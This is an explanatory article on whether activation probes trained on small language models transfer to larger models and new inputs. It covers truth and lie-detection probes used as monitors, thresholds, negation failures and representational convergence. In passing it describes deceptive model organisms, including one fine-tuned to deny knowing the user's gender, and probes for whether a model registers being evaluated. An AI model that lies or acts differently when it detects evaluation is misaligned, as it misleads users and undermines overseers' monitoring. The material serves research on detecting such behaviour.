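# Do probing results from small language models hold for larger models and unfamiliar inputs?

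## What a probe is, and what it means for its result to carry over

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect something a neural network represents, using the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In a language model, the property may be grammatical (whether a word is a noun), factual (whether a statement is true) or related to safety (whether the model is lying, or whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack). Training the probe does not change the model.

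A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector, called the residual stream. Researchers usually take activations from this stream.

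Most probing results come from models much smaller than the ones people want to monitor, and from test inputs that resemble the training inputs. Researchers disagree on how far these results hold for larger models and unfamiliar inputs, partly because "hold" can mean several things.

### How to make a probe

Training a probe starts with labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They ran each one through a frozen model (its weights stay fixed) from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and recorded the residual stream at one layer and one token. For the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), they used layer 15 at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. They chose that spot because swapping in activations there from a statement with the opposite truth value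 shifted the model's output on whether the original statement was true. Each statement thus becomes a vector x with a label, 1 for true and 0 for false.

The simplest classifier needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ₁, average those of the false ones to get μ₀, and subtract. This is the difference-in-means probe:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀, p(x) = σ(θ · x)

The product θ · x multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in θ and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

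A logistic probe has almost the same form:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here, fitting means searching for the weights w and offset b that minimise the average of −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] over the training examples, where y is the label. The fit usually also penalises large weights. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this version to separate correct from incorrect answers.

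Logistic regression and difference-in-means both produce linear probes, which score an activation by a weighted sum. The vector of weights is the probe's direction, and the two methods can give different directions from the same data. Suppose truth lies along one direction in activation space and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression adjusts the weights to cancel the unrelated feature, which may help on data like the training data, but the probe's direction then no longer matches the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression probes and that their directions had more influence on the model's outputs.

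More elaborate probes read more of the network. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a linear probe that averages its score over all the tokens of a prompt, along with several non-linear designs. The word "probe" can also mean testing a model with questions. In *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) "probed" LLaMA-2 models with multiple-choice questions, without using a classifier on activations. Their finding that the 70-billion-parameter model did hardly better on factual recall than the 7-billion one (58.7% against 57.9%) therefore concerns the models' answers.

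### Scores and thresholds

AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones. For example, a lie detector might give three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers the scores 0.5 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, the lie scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

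A monitor in use needs a threshold above which it raises a flag, as well as an ordering. Two further measures then apply. Recall is the share of actual positives that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags two of the three lies, those scored 0.9 and 0.6, and neither honest answer, so its recall is 2/3 and its false positive rate is 0.

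A new kind of input could shift all activations slightly along the probe's direction, raising every score by, say, 0.2. The order stays the same, so AUROC is still 5/6. But the honest answers now score 0.7 and 0.5, and the old threshold flags one of them. Recall rises to 1, and the false positive rate rises from 0 to 1/2. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positives and on negatives, falls from 0.83 to 0.75.

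Correcting how a probe's threshold was set has changed a published result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their lie probe reached a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026), they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After correcting it, they measured a recall of 73.2%.

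### Five claims about a larger model

Suppose a lie probe works on a model with 1 billion parameters. The claim that this result carries over to a model with 100 billion parameters could mean any of five things.

It could mean only that the information is decodable in the larger model: some probe, at some layer, can recover it. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports a result of this sort. Probes for grammaticality succeeded on 13.4% of 67 datasets in Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million parameters, and on 94.0% in the thousandfold larger Qwen3-14B. Decodability is a modest claim, the more so because a rich enough set of random features also permits a linear readout, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*

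Carrying over could also mean that the information sits at the same relative depth, that is, the same fraction of the way through the layers. Cho and colleagues found the best layer for their correctness probe in 11 models. It was the last layer in all three GPT-2 models, but 46% of the way through Llama-3.2-3B and 75% of the way through Qwen2-7B. Probes could decode correctness in all 11 models, with AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97, but a researcher who used GPT-2's best relative depth for Llama-3.2-3B would have picked a layer about half the network away from the best one.

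A more practical claim is that the same recipe works when the probe is retrained on the new model. The labels, the probe design and the rule for choosing layers stay fixed, and only the probe's weights are learned again. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from six layers spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the depth of any model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) takes it for granted that each new model needs its own probe, and its comparison of 20 models tests whether the same recipe works across them.

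A much stronger claim is that the trained classifier itself works on the larger model. Chen and colleagues list activations as having 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-2-7B and 8,192 in LLaMA-2-70B, so the classifier's weights can't be applied to the larger model without some mapping between the two spaces. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tries this approach on two very small models.

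Finally, the claim may be that scores follow a regular trend with model size, so that results from small models predict the score on the next size up. Wu and Wei tested this by fitting a curve to the smaller members of a model family and checking it against the next larger one. The experimenter's choices can also produce a trend. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used 36 pairs of prompt wordings to build probes to detect whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. On the same four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another.

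These claims don't all imply one another. If a transferred classifier works, the information must be decodable in the larger model, but the information can be decodable there even if the transferred classifier fails. A recipe can also succeed at every size tested so far without showing a trend that would justify predictions about other sizes.

### New inputs to the same model

All five claims concern a change of model. A probe can also fail on the model it was trained on when the inputs change. Out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from the probe's training inputs, and using a larger model does not necessarily make the probe more accurate on them. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes estimated language learners' proficiency from their writing. Larger models generally gave more accurate probes on familiar data, but on new collections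 of texts accuracy fell, and the model size that gave the most accurate probe varied irregularly.

The simplest shift is one of topic, as when a probe trained on statements about cities is tested on statements about companies. A shift of style changes the wording, structure or length and may keep the same topic. Inserting "not" is a small change in wording that has large effects, perhaps because it changes how truth relates to probability. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text for plain city statements, but at −0.63 for negated ones, since "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false. A probe that had picked up probability instead of truth would do very well on the plain statements but tend to rank false negated statements above true ones. For length, Kramár and colleagues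 found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

In a shift of task, the same label covers a different behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained lie probes on replies in which a model had followed an instruction to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lie, including a game in which the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

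It also matters who wrote the text. Text is on-policy if the probed model wrote it and off-policy if a person or another model did. If most of the lies in a training set were on-policy and most of the honest replies were not, a probe could score well by recognising authorship. Hollinsworth and colleagues added off-policy examples to the on-policy parts of their training data to prevent this. Their data is still entirely off-policy for almost all the models they probe, whereas a deployed monitor is used on text written by the model it monitors.

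The last kind of shift is in how the behaviour arose. Lying can be prompted, when the prompt asks or pushes the model to lie, or trained, when fine-tuning has instilled the lie. Researchers study trained lying with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. One of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms treats the user as female, choosing feminine word forms in French translations, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Its prompt contains no instruction to lie, so a probe that responds to such instructions would have nothing to detect.

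### Decodable does not mean used

Probing developed in linguistics-minded research on language models, where researchers first worried about the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high accuracy shows that a model encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label that stays the same in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

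On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on randomly assigned labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but their selectivities, the gaps between the two scores, were 4.5 and 26.0. ELMo's first layer also gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a control but objects that this one is too artificial, because a word like "love" must always take the same label, which no natural language would require.

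Another problem, central to Belinkov's (2021) survey *Probing Classifiers*, is that the model and the probe are trained separately, so finding a property with a probe does not establish that the model uses it. To establish that, researchers have to intervene in the model. Belinkov reports mixed results from early attempts. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) concluded that probes can identify features the model relies on, while Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes read easily and found that the model's performance did not necessarily fall much.

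Later interventions also show a mismatch between what a probe can read and what affects the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of component features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's answer flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models, where some activations influenced the model's count of objects although a probe could barely read the count from them.

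A monitor can work well by detecting a feature that the model never uses, as long as the feature keeps occurring with the behaviour. Whether it does depends on the inputs, so the monitor may fail on new ones.

### Why it matters, and three views

Probes are attractive monitors because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so they add little computation. By contrast, a second language model that checks every exchange can double the cost of running the first, as Kramár and colleagues note. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. Researchers outside AI companies, however, need models whose weights they can download, and they often choose small ones to save computing power. Cooney and colleagues observed in June 2026 that most of the evidence on lie detection came from models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024.

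Researchers disagree about whether probing results carry over to larger models and unfamiliar inputs. Some conclude that results carry over and improve with model size, because larger models represent properties such as truth more clearly and more generally. Others conclude that a probe learns whatever happened to separate its training examples, so a high score is weak evidence about other inputs at any model size. A third group concludes that a probe can handle unfamiliar inputs if its training examples are broad and well balanced, and that using a larger model does not make up for examples that lack these qualities.

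## The view that results carry over and improve with model size

The argument for this view is that language models are trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and some concepts help with that across many subjects. Truth is plausibly one of them. Encyclopaedias, textbooks and help forums mostly contain true statements, so a model that can tell true from false can predict all of them a little better. Simpler patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, may take up most of a small model's capacity, while a larger model has room for the concept itself. So a concept that a small model represents weakly, or only for one topic, should have a cleaner and more general direction in a large model. A probe's score on a small model would then be roughly a lower bound on what the same method achieves on a larger one.

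### Truth in three sizes of LLaMA-2

The best-known evidence for this view is from October 2023, when Marks and Tegmark asked whether LLaMA-2 models represent truth the same way across subjects and sentence forms. Each of their datasets used a single template, such as "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y", with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other datasets negated such statements with "not", or joined two of them with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark chose easy statements so that a probe's failure would reflect how the model represents truth rather than gaps in its knowledge. For further tests, they used three messier datasets from earlier work, on companies, common claims and assorted facts.

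They trained probes on one dataset, or on one dataset and its opposite, and tested them on all the others. They used three fitting methods on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the probes transferred better in the larger models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish vocabulary with all three fitting methods, even though the two kinds of statement have different subjects and templates.

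A probe could have done this by detecting probable text, since true statements about Spanish words also tend to be more probable. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate passages ending in the most likely next token from passages ending in the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones, so the models' activations contain information about truth beyond probability.

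Plots of the activations suggest that larger models separate true number comparisons from false ones more consistently. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

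An intervention experiment also supports this view, with one exception. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far this shifted the model towards labelling them true, where 0 is no effect and 1 is the model's confidence for true statements. For difference-in-means directions, the score for the one trained on number comparisons rose from 0.26 in the 13-billion-parameter model to 0.66 in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the score for the one trained on city statements and their negations fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81. Difference-in-means probes trained on the same city data also classified statements poorly in the larger model, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

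Three model sizes from one family are weak evidence of a general trend. The statements were also uncontroversial, so the probes may have detected what people commonly believe rather than what is true.

### Why training on opposites helped

Probes transferred better when the training set included both statements and their opposites. Marks and Tegmark's explanation also shows why a larger model might help, and a simplified version takes only a few lines of algebra.

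Suppose the activations contain two features: truth, and close association, which is high whenever a statement pairs names that often occur together. Like probability, association goes with truth in plain city statements and against it in negated ones. Let t be the difference in activations that goes with truth and c the difference that goes with association, and assume that the two are perpendicular. The difference-in-means directions are then

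θ(plain) = t + c, θ(negated) = t − c

and the cosine of the angle between them is

(|t|² − |c|²) / (|t|² + |c|²).

If the model represents only association, the cosine is −1 and the two directions are opposite. If both features are equally strong, the cosine is 0 and the directions are perpendicular. If truth dominates, the cosine approaches 1 and the directions align. Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements in the 13-billion-parameter model. Plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in early layers, then in perpendicular directions, and finally in the same direction in later layers.

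The algebra also predicts when a probe will transfer. A probe trained on plain statements scores true negated statements above false ones by (t + c) · (t − c) = |t|² − |c|² on average. When association is the stronger feature, this number is negative and the probe tends to score false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements averages the two directions, which cancels c and leaves t. In this simple picture, balanced training data matters less for a larger model if its t is large compared with its c, because plain statements alone then give nearly the right direction.

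The cancelling of an unwanted feature may not explain every improvement. Adding negated city statements to the training data mostly improved accuracy on negated Spanish statements, which might only mean that the training data now included the word "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements improved accuracy on datasets that resemble neither, and cancelling is a better explanation for that result.

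### Later evidence from more models

Training a probe on plain statements and testing it on negated ones is demanding, because the training data doesn't help the probe separate truth from association. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on eight Llama models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using six topics: animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish words. For each topic, the training and test statements contained the same facts and differed only in the negation, which flips the label.

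| Models | Topics (out of six) on which probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues attribute negation failures to the weaker models, which in their view have no consistent truth direction to find, whereas some earlier researchers had blamed the probes. They report that four probe designs, one of them a small neural network, performed almost identically to one another on both Llama-2-13B-Chat and the more capable models. They also ruled out that the probes construct a truth direction by themselves. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for animal statements had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

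Bao and colleagues set a low bar for the counts in the table, though, treating any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. A rise from zero topics to six therefore means that the probes went from chance or worse to better than chance on six topics, but they may still be too inaccurate to use. The counts also track general capability more closely than parameter count, since the newer 8-billion-parameter model matches the older 13-billion-parameter one.

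Their tests on questions are more useful evidence of generality. They trained probes on simple statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 64.1% of the answers that the probe accepted, which made up 80% of the total. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, probes trained on simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

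The pattern may extend beyond truth. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied whether a model keeps track of pairings given in its prompt. Each prompt listed six entities with a one-word task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. They tested whether a probe on the last token could recover the right task. Guessing among the six tasks would give an accuracy of 0.167.

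Ravulapalli and Chadha used Pythia, a family of open models released with snapshots from many points in training. Probe accuracy stayed near chance throughout training in the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, but ended between 0.65 and 0.71 in those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. This looks more like a threshold than a steady improvement, because going from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters made little difference. Size alone is not enough, since accuracy in the 1.4-billion-parameter model climbed during training.

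The probes in this comparison always used the middle layer, which may not suit every model equally. In a second implementation, the same researchers chose the layer using separate data and reached 0.972 on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the choice of layer matters a great deal. They still found no improvement during training in the 410-million-parameter model, so a badly chosen layer is a less likely explanation for the small models' failure.

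Ravulapalli and Chadha's evidence has other gaps. They left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia because of duplicate weights. They also report results for OLMo-2, another open family, but the code for those probes is missing and the scores don't rise with size. The 1-billion-parameter model ended at 2.33 times the guessing rate, and the 13-billion-parameter model at 1.58 times. On the mistakes the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia made late in training, a probe on the final activations had no detectable advantage over a classifier trained on the model's scores for the candidate answers.

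### From easy questions to hard ones

Trainers of a probe for a very capable model could label only the easier cases and would have to hope that the probe carries over to answers they can't check. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can do this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

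The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, difficulty meant the size of the smaller number. A probe that learned to predict the model's answer would fail here, because Bob's answers are wrong. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79 for the correct answer, compared with 0.53 for probes trained to predict Bob's wrong answers and 0.87 for probes trained on hard questions with Alice in the prompt. It therefore recovered 75% of the gap between the two. This share was larger for more capable base models, as the optimistic view predicts.

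Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as the best layer's probe. The experiment is only a stand-in for questions beyond human ability, because the researchers had the answers to all the questions and "hard" meant hard relative to the rest of the dataset.

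### Do capable models converge?

All these studies track particular concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that capable neural networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The paper gives several reasons. Each extra task that a network must solve rules out some representations, so few can serve for many tasks at once. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to come close to it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

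Convergence would matter for probes because of a property of the difference-in-means score. For a new activation x, the score is

θ · x = (average of xᵢ · x over true training examples) − (average of xⱼ · x over false ones).

A retrained probe's score depends only on the inner products between pairs of activations. If two models gave the same inner product for every pair of inputs, retrained probes would score identically on both, even if one model's activations had twice as many dimensions. Full convergence would therefore guarantee that a probing method carries over. Partial convergence gives a weaker guarantee that depends on what the models have in common.

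Huh and colleagues mainly compared models by the neighbours they share. They took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The similarity score is the average share of neighbours that two models have in common. Better language models had higher similarity scores with vision models, but the highest was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, where unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

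Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise products at once, so it is closer to what a linear probe uses. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA gives large models higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Even two sets of random activations have a CKA above zero, and the excess grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of values in an activation and n is the number of inputs. In Huh and colleagues' setting, d/n goes up to 8. Wider models therefore look more alike. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and having more pairs raises the chance of a high score.

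Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they find the score τ that only about 5% of shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score s to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with τ at 0.4, for instance, shrinks to about 0.17.

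The correction removes much of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry. Linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them. This weakens the case for inferring that linear probes will carry over, because a linear probe's score depends on the overall geometry, which shared neighbours constrain only loosely.

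Even the agreement on neighbours may be only rough. In a set of only 1,024 captions, two models can agree on a neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the share of common neighbours for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also tested 55 language models and found that the earlier trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks did not continue in recent models, whose similarity to a vision model had levelled off.

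Most of this dispute concerns comparisons between images and text, whereas applying a probing method from a small language model to a larger one involves only text. Text-only comparisons give the optimistic view more support. In the enlarged collections, pairs of models of the same kind, such as the 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. Koepke and colleagues also had six language models process long descriptions of images from the same category. The models ranked the similarity of the descriptions in much the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared features extracted from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found them most similar in the middle layers, although another measure in the same study gave a generally different pattern.

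High overall agreement between two models still doesn't show that they represent any one concept the same way. Subject matter and style account for much of the variation between texts, so two models could agree closely on those and differ on the single direction that separates true from false. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about, because they can't separate a feature from others that vary along with it. A truth probe faces the same difficulty, since it might be detecting common belief instead. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but finds no good reason to think they are converging on an underlying reality. That milder position would be enough for probing, which needs the models to resemble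 each other, whatever the reason.

The hypothesis may offer little support for extending results from small models to larger ones. Huh and colleagues summarize their results on vision models as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". If the same is true of language models, convergence is a good reason to expect results from one capable model to hold for another, but a poor reason to expect results from a weak model to do so.

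### Why small-model failures and successes would count differently

If concepts become clearer with size, a probe's failure on a small model is weak evidence that it will fail on a large one. Someone who had tested only Llama-2-7B on negation, or only the 410-million-parameter Pythia on pairings, would have concluded that the information was missing, which is wrong for larger models. A success should carry over, since a larger model is at least as likely to represent the concept. Researchers with little computing power can therefore get useful positive results from small models, though a negative result needs checking on a bigger model before they give up on the method.

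A probe's success on a small model is weaker evidence that the method will work on a larger one than it seems, because the probe may have found something closely associated with the intended concept instead of the concept itself. Only success that includes transfer to quite different inputs is evidence that the probe found the general direction that larger models are supposed to represent more clearly. The inference also applies only when the probe is retrained on the larger model, at a layer chosen for that model.

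Inferring from a failure that the model was too small has a different drawback. If every failure is explained this way, no experiment on an affordable model could count against the view. To be testable, the view has to make predictions about series of models. The clearest evidence against it would be a model family in which transfer got worse as the models grew, even with the same training data, the same rule for choosing layers, and statements that all the models could judge correctly. A concept that transfers well in a small model but cannot be decoded at any layer of a larger one would also be strong evidence against it.

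Larger models may represent truth more clearly and also represent many more of the features that happen to accompany it in a training set. In the algebra above, c would then grow along with t. Whether a probe transfers depends on which grows faster, and the argument from text prediction gives no reason why t must always grow faster.

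## The view that a probe learns its training set

Larger models may represent truth more clearly, but fitting a probe still means finding a direction that separates two groups of training examples, whatever makes them different. If the true statements in a training set also differ from the false ones in wording, topic or source, the probe can use those differences instead of truth. It will then do well on new examples from the same source but may fail on anything else. On this view, high accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence of how the probe will do on other inputs, and weaker still for other models, which may represent the accidental differences more or less strongly.

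The criticism goes back to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), in which Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell. That method trained small neural networks on a model's activations to classify statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions as true or false. On a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, the probes worked well on subjects missing from their training data. At the last layer, they correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts and 72.2% of those about companies.

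Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Across three late layers, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated facts and between 43% and 56% on negated company statements. Five of the six results were worse than guessing. Next they added the plain versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements about the other subject. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%. They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not elsewhere. They thought that training on more kinds of sentence would probably give better probes, but would not remove the general worry about kinds of input still missing from the data.

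### A worked example with two features

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for truth and one for style. In the training set, the true statements all come from an encyclopaedia and sit at (1, 3), while the false ones all come from informal forum posts and sit at (−1, −3), so style is three times as strong as truth. A difference-in-means probe subtracts the false average from the true average, which gives the weights (2, 6), and classifies a statement as true if its weighted sum is above zero.

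A true statement in the encyclopaedia's style scores 2 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 20. A true statement in the informal style is at (1, −3) and scores 2 × 1 − 6 × 3 = −16, so the probe classifies it as false. A false statement in the encyclopaedia's style scores 16. If all the true statements are informal and all the false ones are in the encyclopaedia's style, every false statement outranks every true one and AUROC drops from 1 to 0.

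A better method of fitting the probe would not help. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights finds the same direction, because truth and style always vary together in the training set. Training on true and false statements in both styles does help. The averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the weights become (2, 0), and the informal true statement scores 2, so the probe classifies it correctly. The view that training data determines how well a probe works on unfamiliar inputs builds on this result.

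Suppose a larger model represents truth four times as strongly and style as strongly as before. Training on one style now gives the weights (8, 6), and the informal true statement, now at (4, −3), scores 14. The probe classifies it correctly even though the training data haven't changed. But if style also grows, from 3 to 6, the weights are (8, 12) and the statement scores −40, so the probe misclassifies it again.

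| Truth | Style | Styles in training | Weights | Score of a true statement, encyclopaedia style | Score of a true statement, informal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | one | (2, 6) | 20 | −16 |
| 1 | 3 | both | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | one | (8, 6) | 50 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | one | (8, 12) | 104 | −40 |

If truth has strength t and style has strength s, a probe trained on one style gives the informal true statement a score of 2(t² − s²), so the condition for transfer is the same as for association and negation. Theory alone does not determine which feature grows faster with model size, so researchers have had to measure it, including for style in the Gemma 3 models.

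Scores on familiar data don't show whether a probe will work on unfamiliar inputs either. In the last row of the table, the probe separates its training examples by the widest margin and makes its worst error on the other style. A researcher who saw only the encyclopaedia column would conclude that the probe improves steadily with model size.

### Why even random features allow a linear readout

A probe can succeed on features that no training has shaped. Kutluozen and colleagues derive this from older work on random features. Replace the network with d random functions of the input, and ask a linear probe to recover k quantities, such as the positions of objects in a picture. If each quantity varies smoothly enough with the input, then with probability at least 1 − δ some linear readout recovers them all with a mean squared error of at most ε, provided that

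d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

Here K is an upper limit on the size of any random feature, and R measures how complicated the quantities are as functions of the input. In the proof, each quantity is a weighted average over all the random features that could have been drawn. The d features drawn approximate that average as a poll approximates an election result, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For one quantity with K = 1 and R = 2, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.1 require 2 × 2 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 800 features. Activations in current language models have thousands of numbers.

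R can be large for a complicated quantity, which may then need far more random features than any model has. Truth seems to be such a quantity, since the truth probes that Bao and colleagues trained on a model with random weights performed close to chance. The proposition therefore does not explain away the success of truth probes on trained models, but it does show that a linear readout can exist when the property is only a minor part of what the activations contain.

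Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to tell whether a set of properties dominates a representation:

- **Reverse predictivity** turns the probe around. It predicts the activations from the properties and reports the share of the activations' variance that this explains. If an activation holds one property and 99 unrelated numbers that vary just as much, a probe recovers the property perfectly, yet the property explains only 1% of the variance.
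- **Spectral concentration** tests whether the directions along which activations vary most are linear functions of the properties.
- **Out-of-distribution generalization** trains the probe under one condition and tests it under another.

Low scores rule out a representation organised mainly around the chosen properties, but high scores don't prove that there is one.

They tested only vision models, apart from a simulation with a small neural network. They drew scenes of people and animals in two visual styles with the same possible layouts, then trained linear probes on Meta's image model DINOv3 to recover the positions. Predicted and actual positions had a correlation of 0.91 when a probe was tested on the style it was trained on, and 0.65 when it was tested on the other style. With random weights in the network, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. So training had given the model directions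 that still partly work when the style changes, and the advantage over random weights was as large across styles as within one.

A probe recovered 0.855 of the variance in positions from the smallest of three DINOv3 image models and 0.914 from the largest. The positions explained less of the variance in the largest model's activations, 0.169 compared with 0.257 in the smallest. Correlations across styles were nearly the same, at 0.47, 0.46 and 0.48 from smallest to largest. In this one family of image models, better decoding on familiar data therefore brought almost no gain on unfamiliar data. The diagnostics still need testing on language models.

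### Negation, counting and arithmetic

The most detailed evidence on where truth probes fail in language models comes from Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a separate linear probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and report most fully on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their statements about cities included single facts, negations, pairs of facts, and counts such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. They also used sums with one, two or three operations, each with a right or wrong answer.

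Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well to negated statements.

The two-feature example closely matches this reversal. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that separates true from false the same way for all sentences with one that flips when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general one about 0.1. By layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. A researcher who probed only layer 7 would have found a direction that is excellent at classifying plain statements but useless for negated ones.

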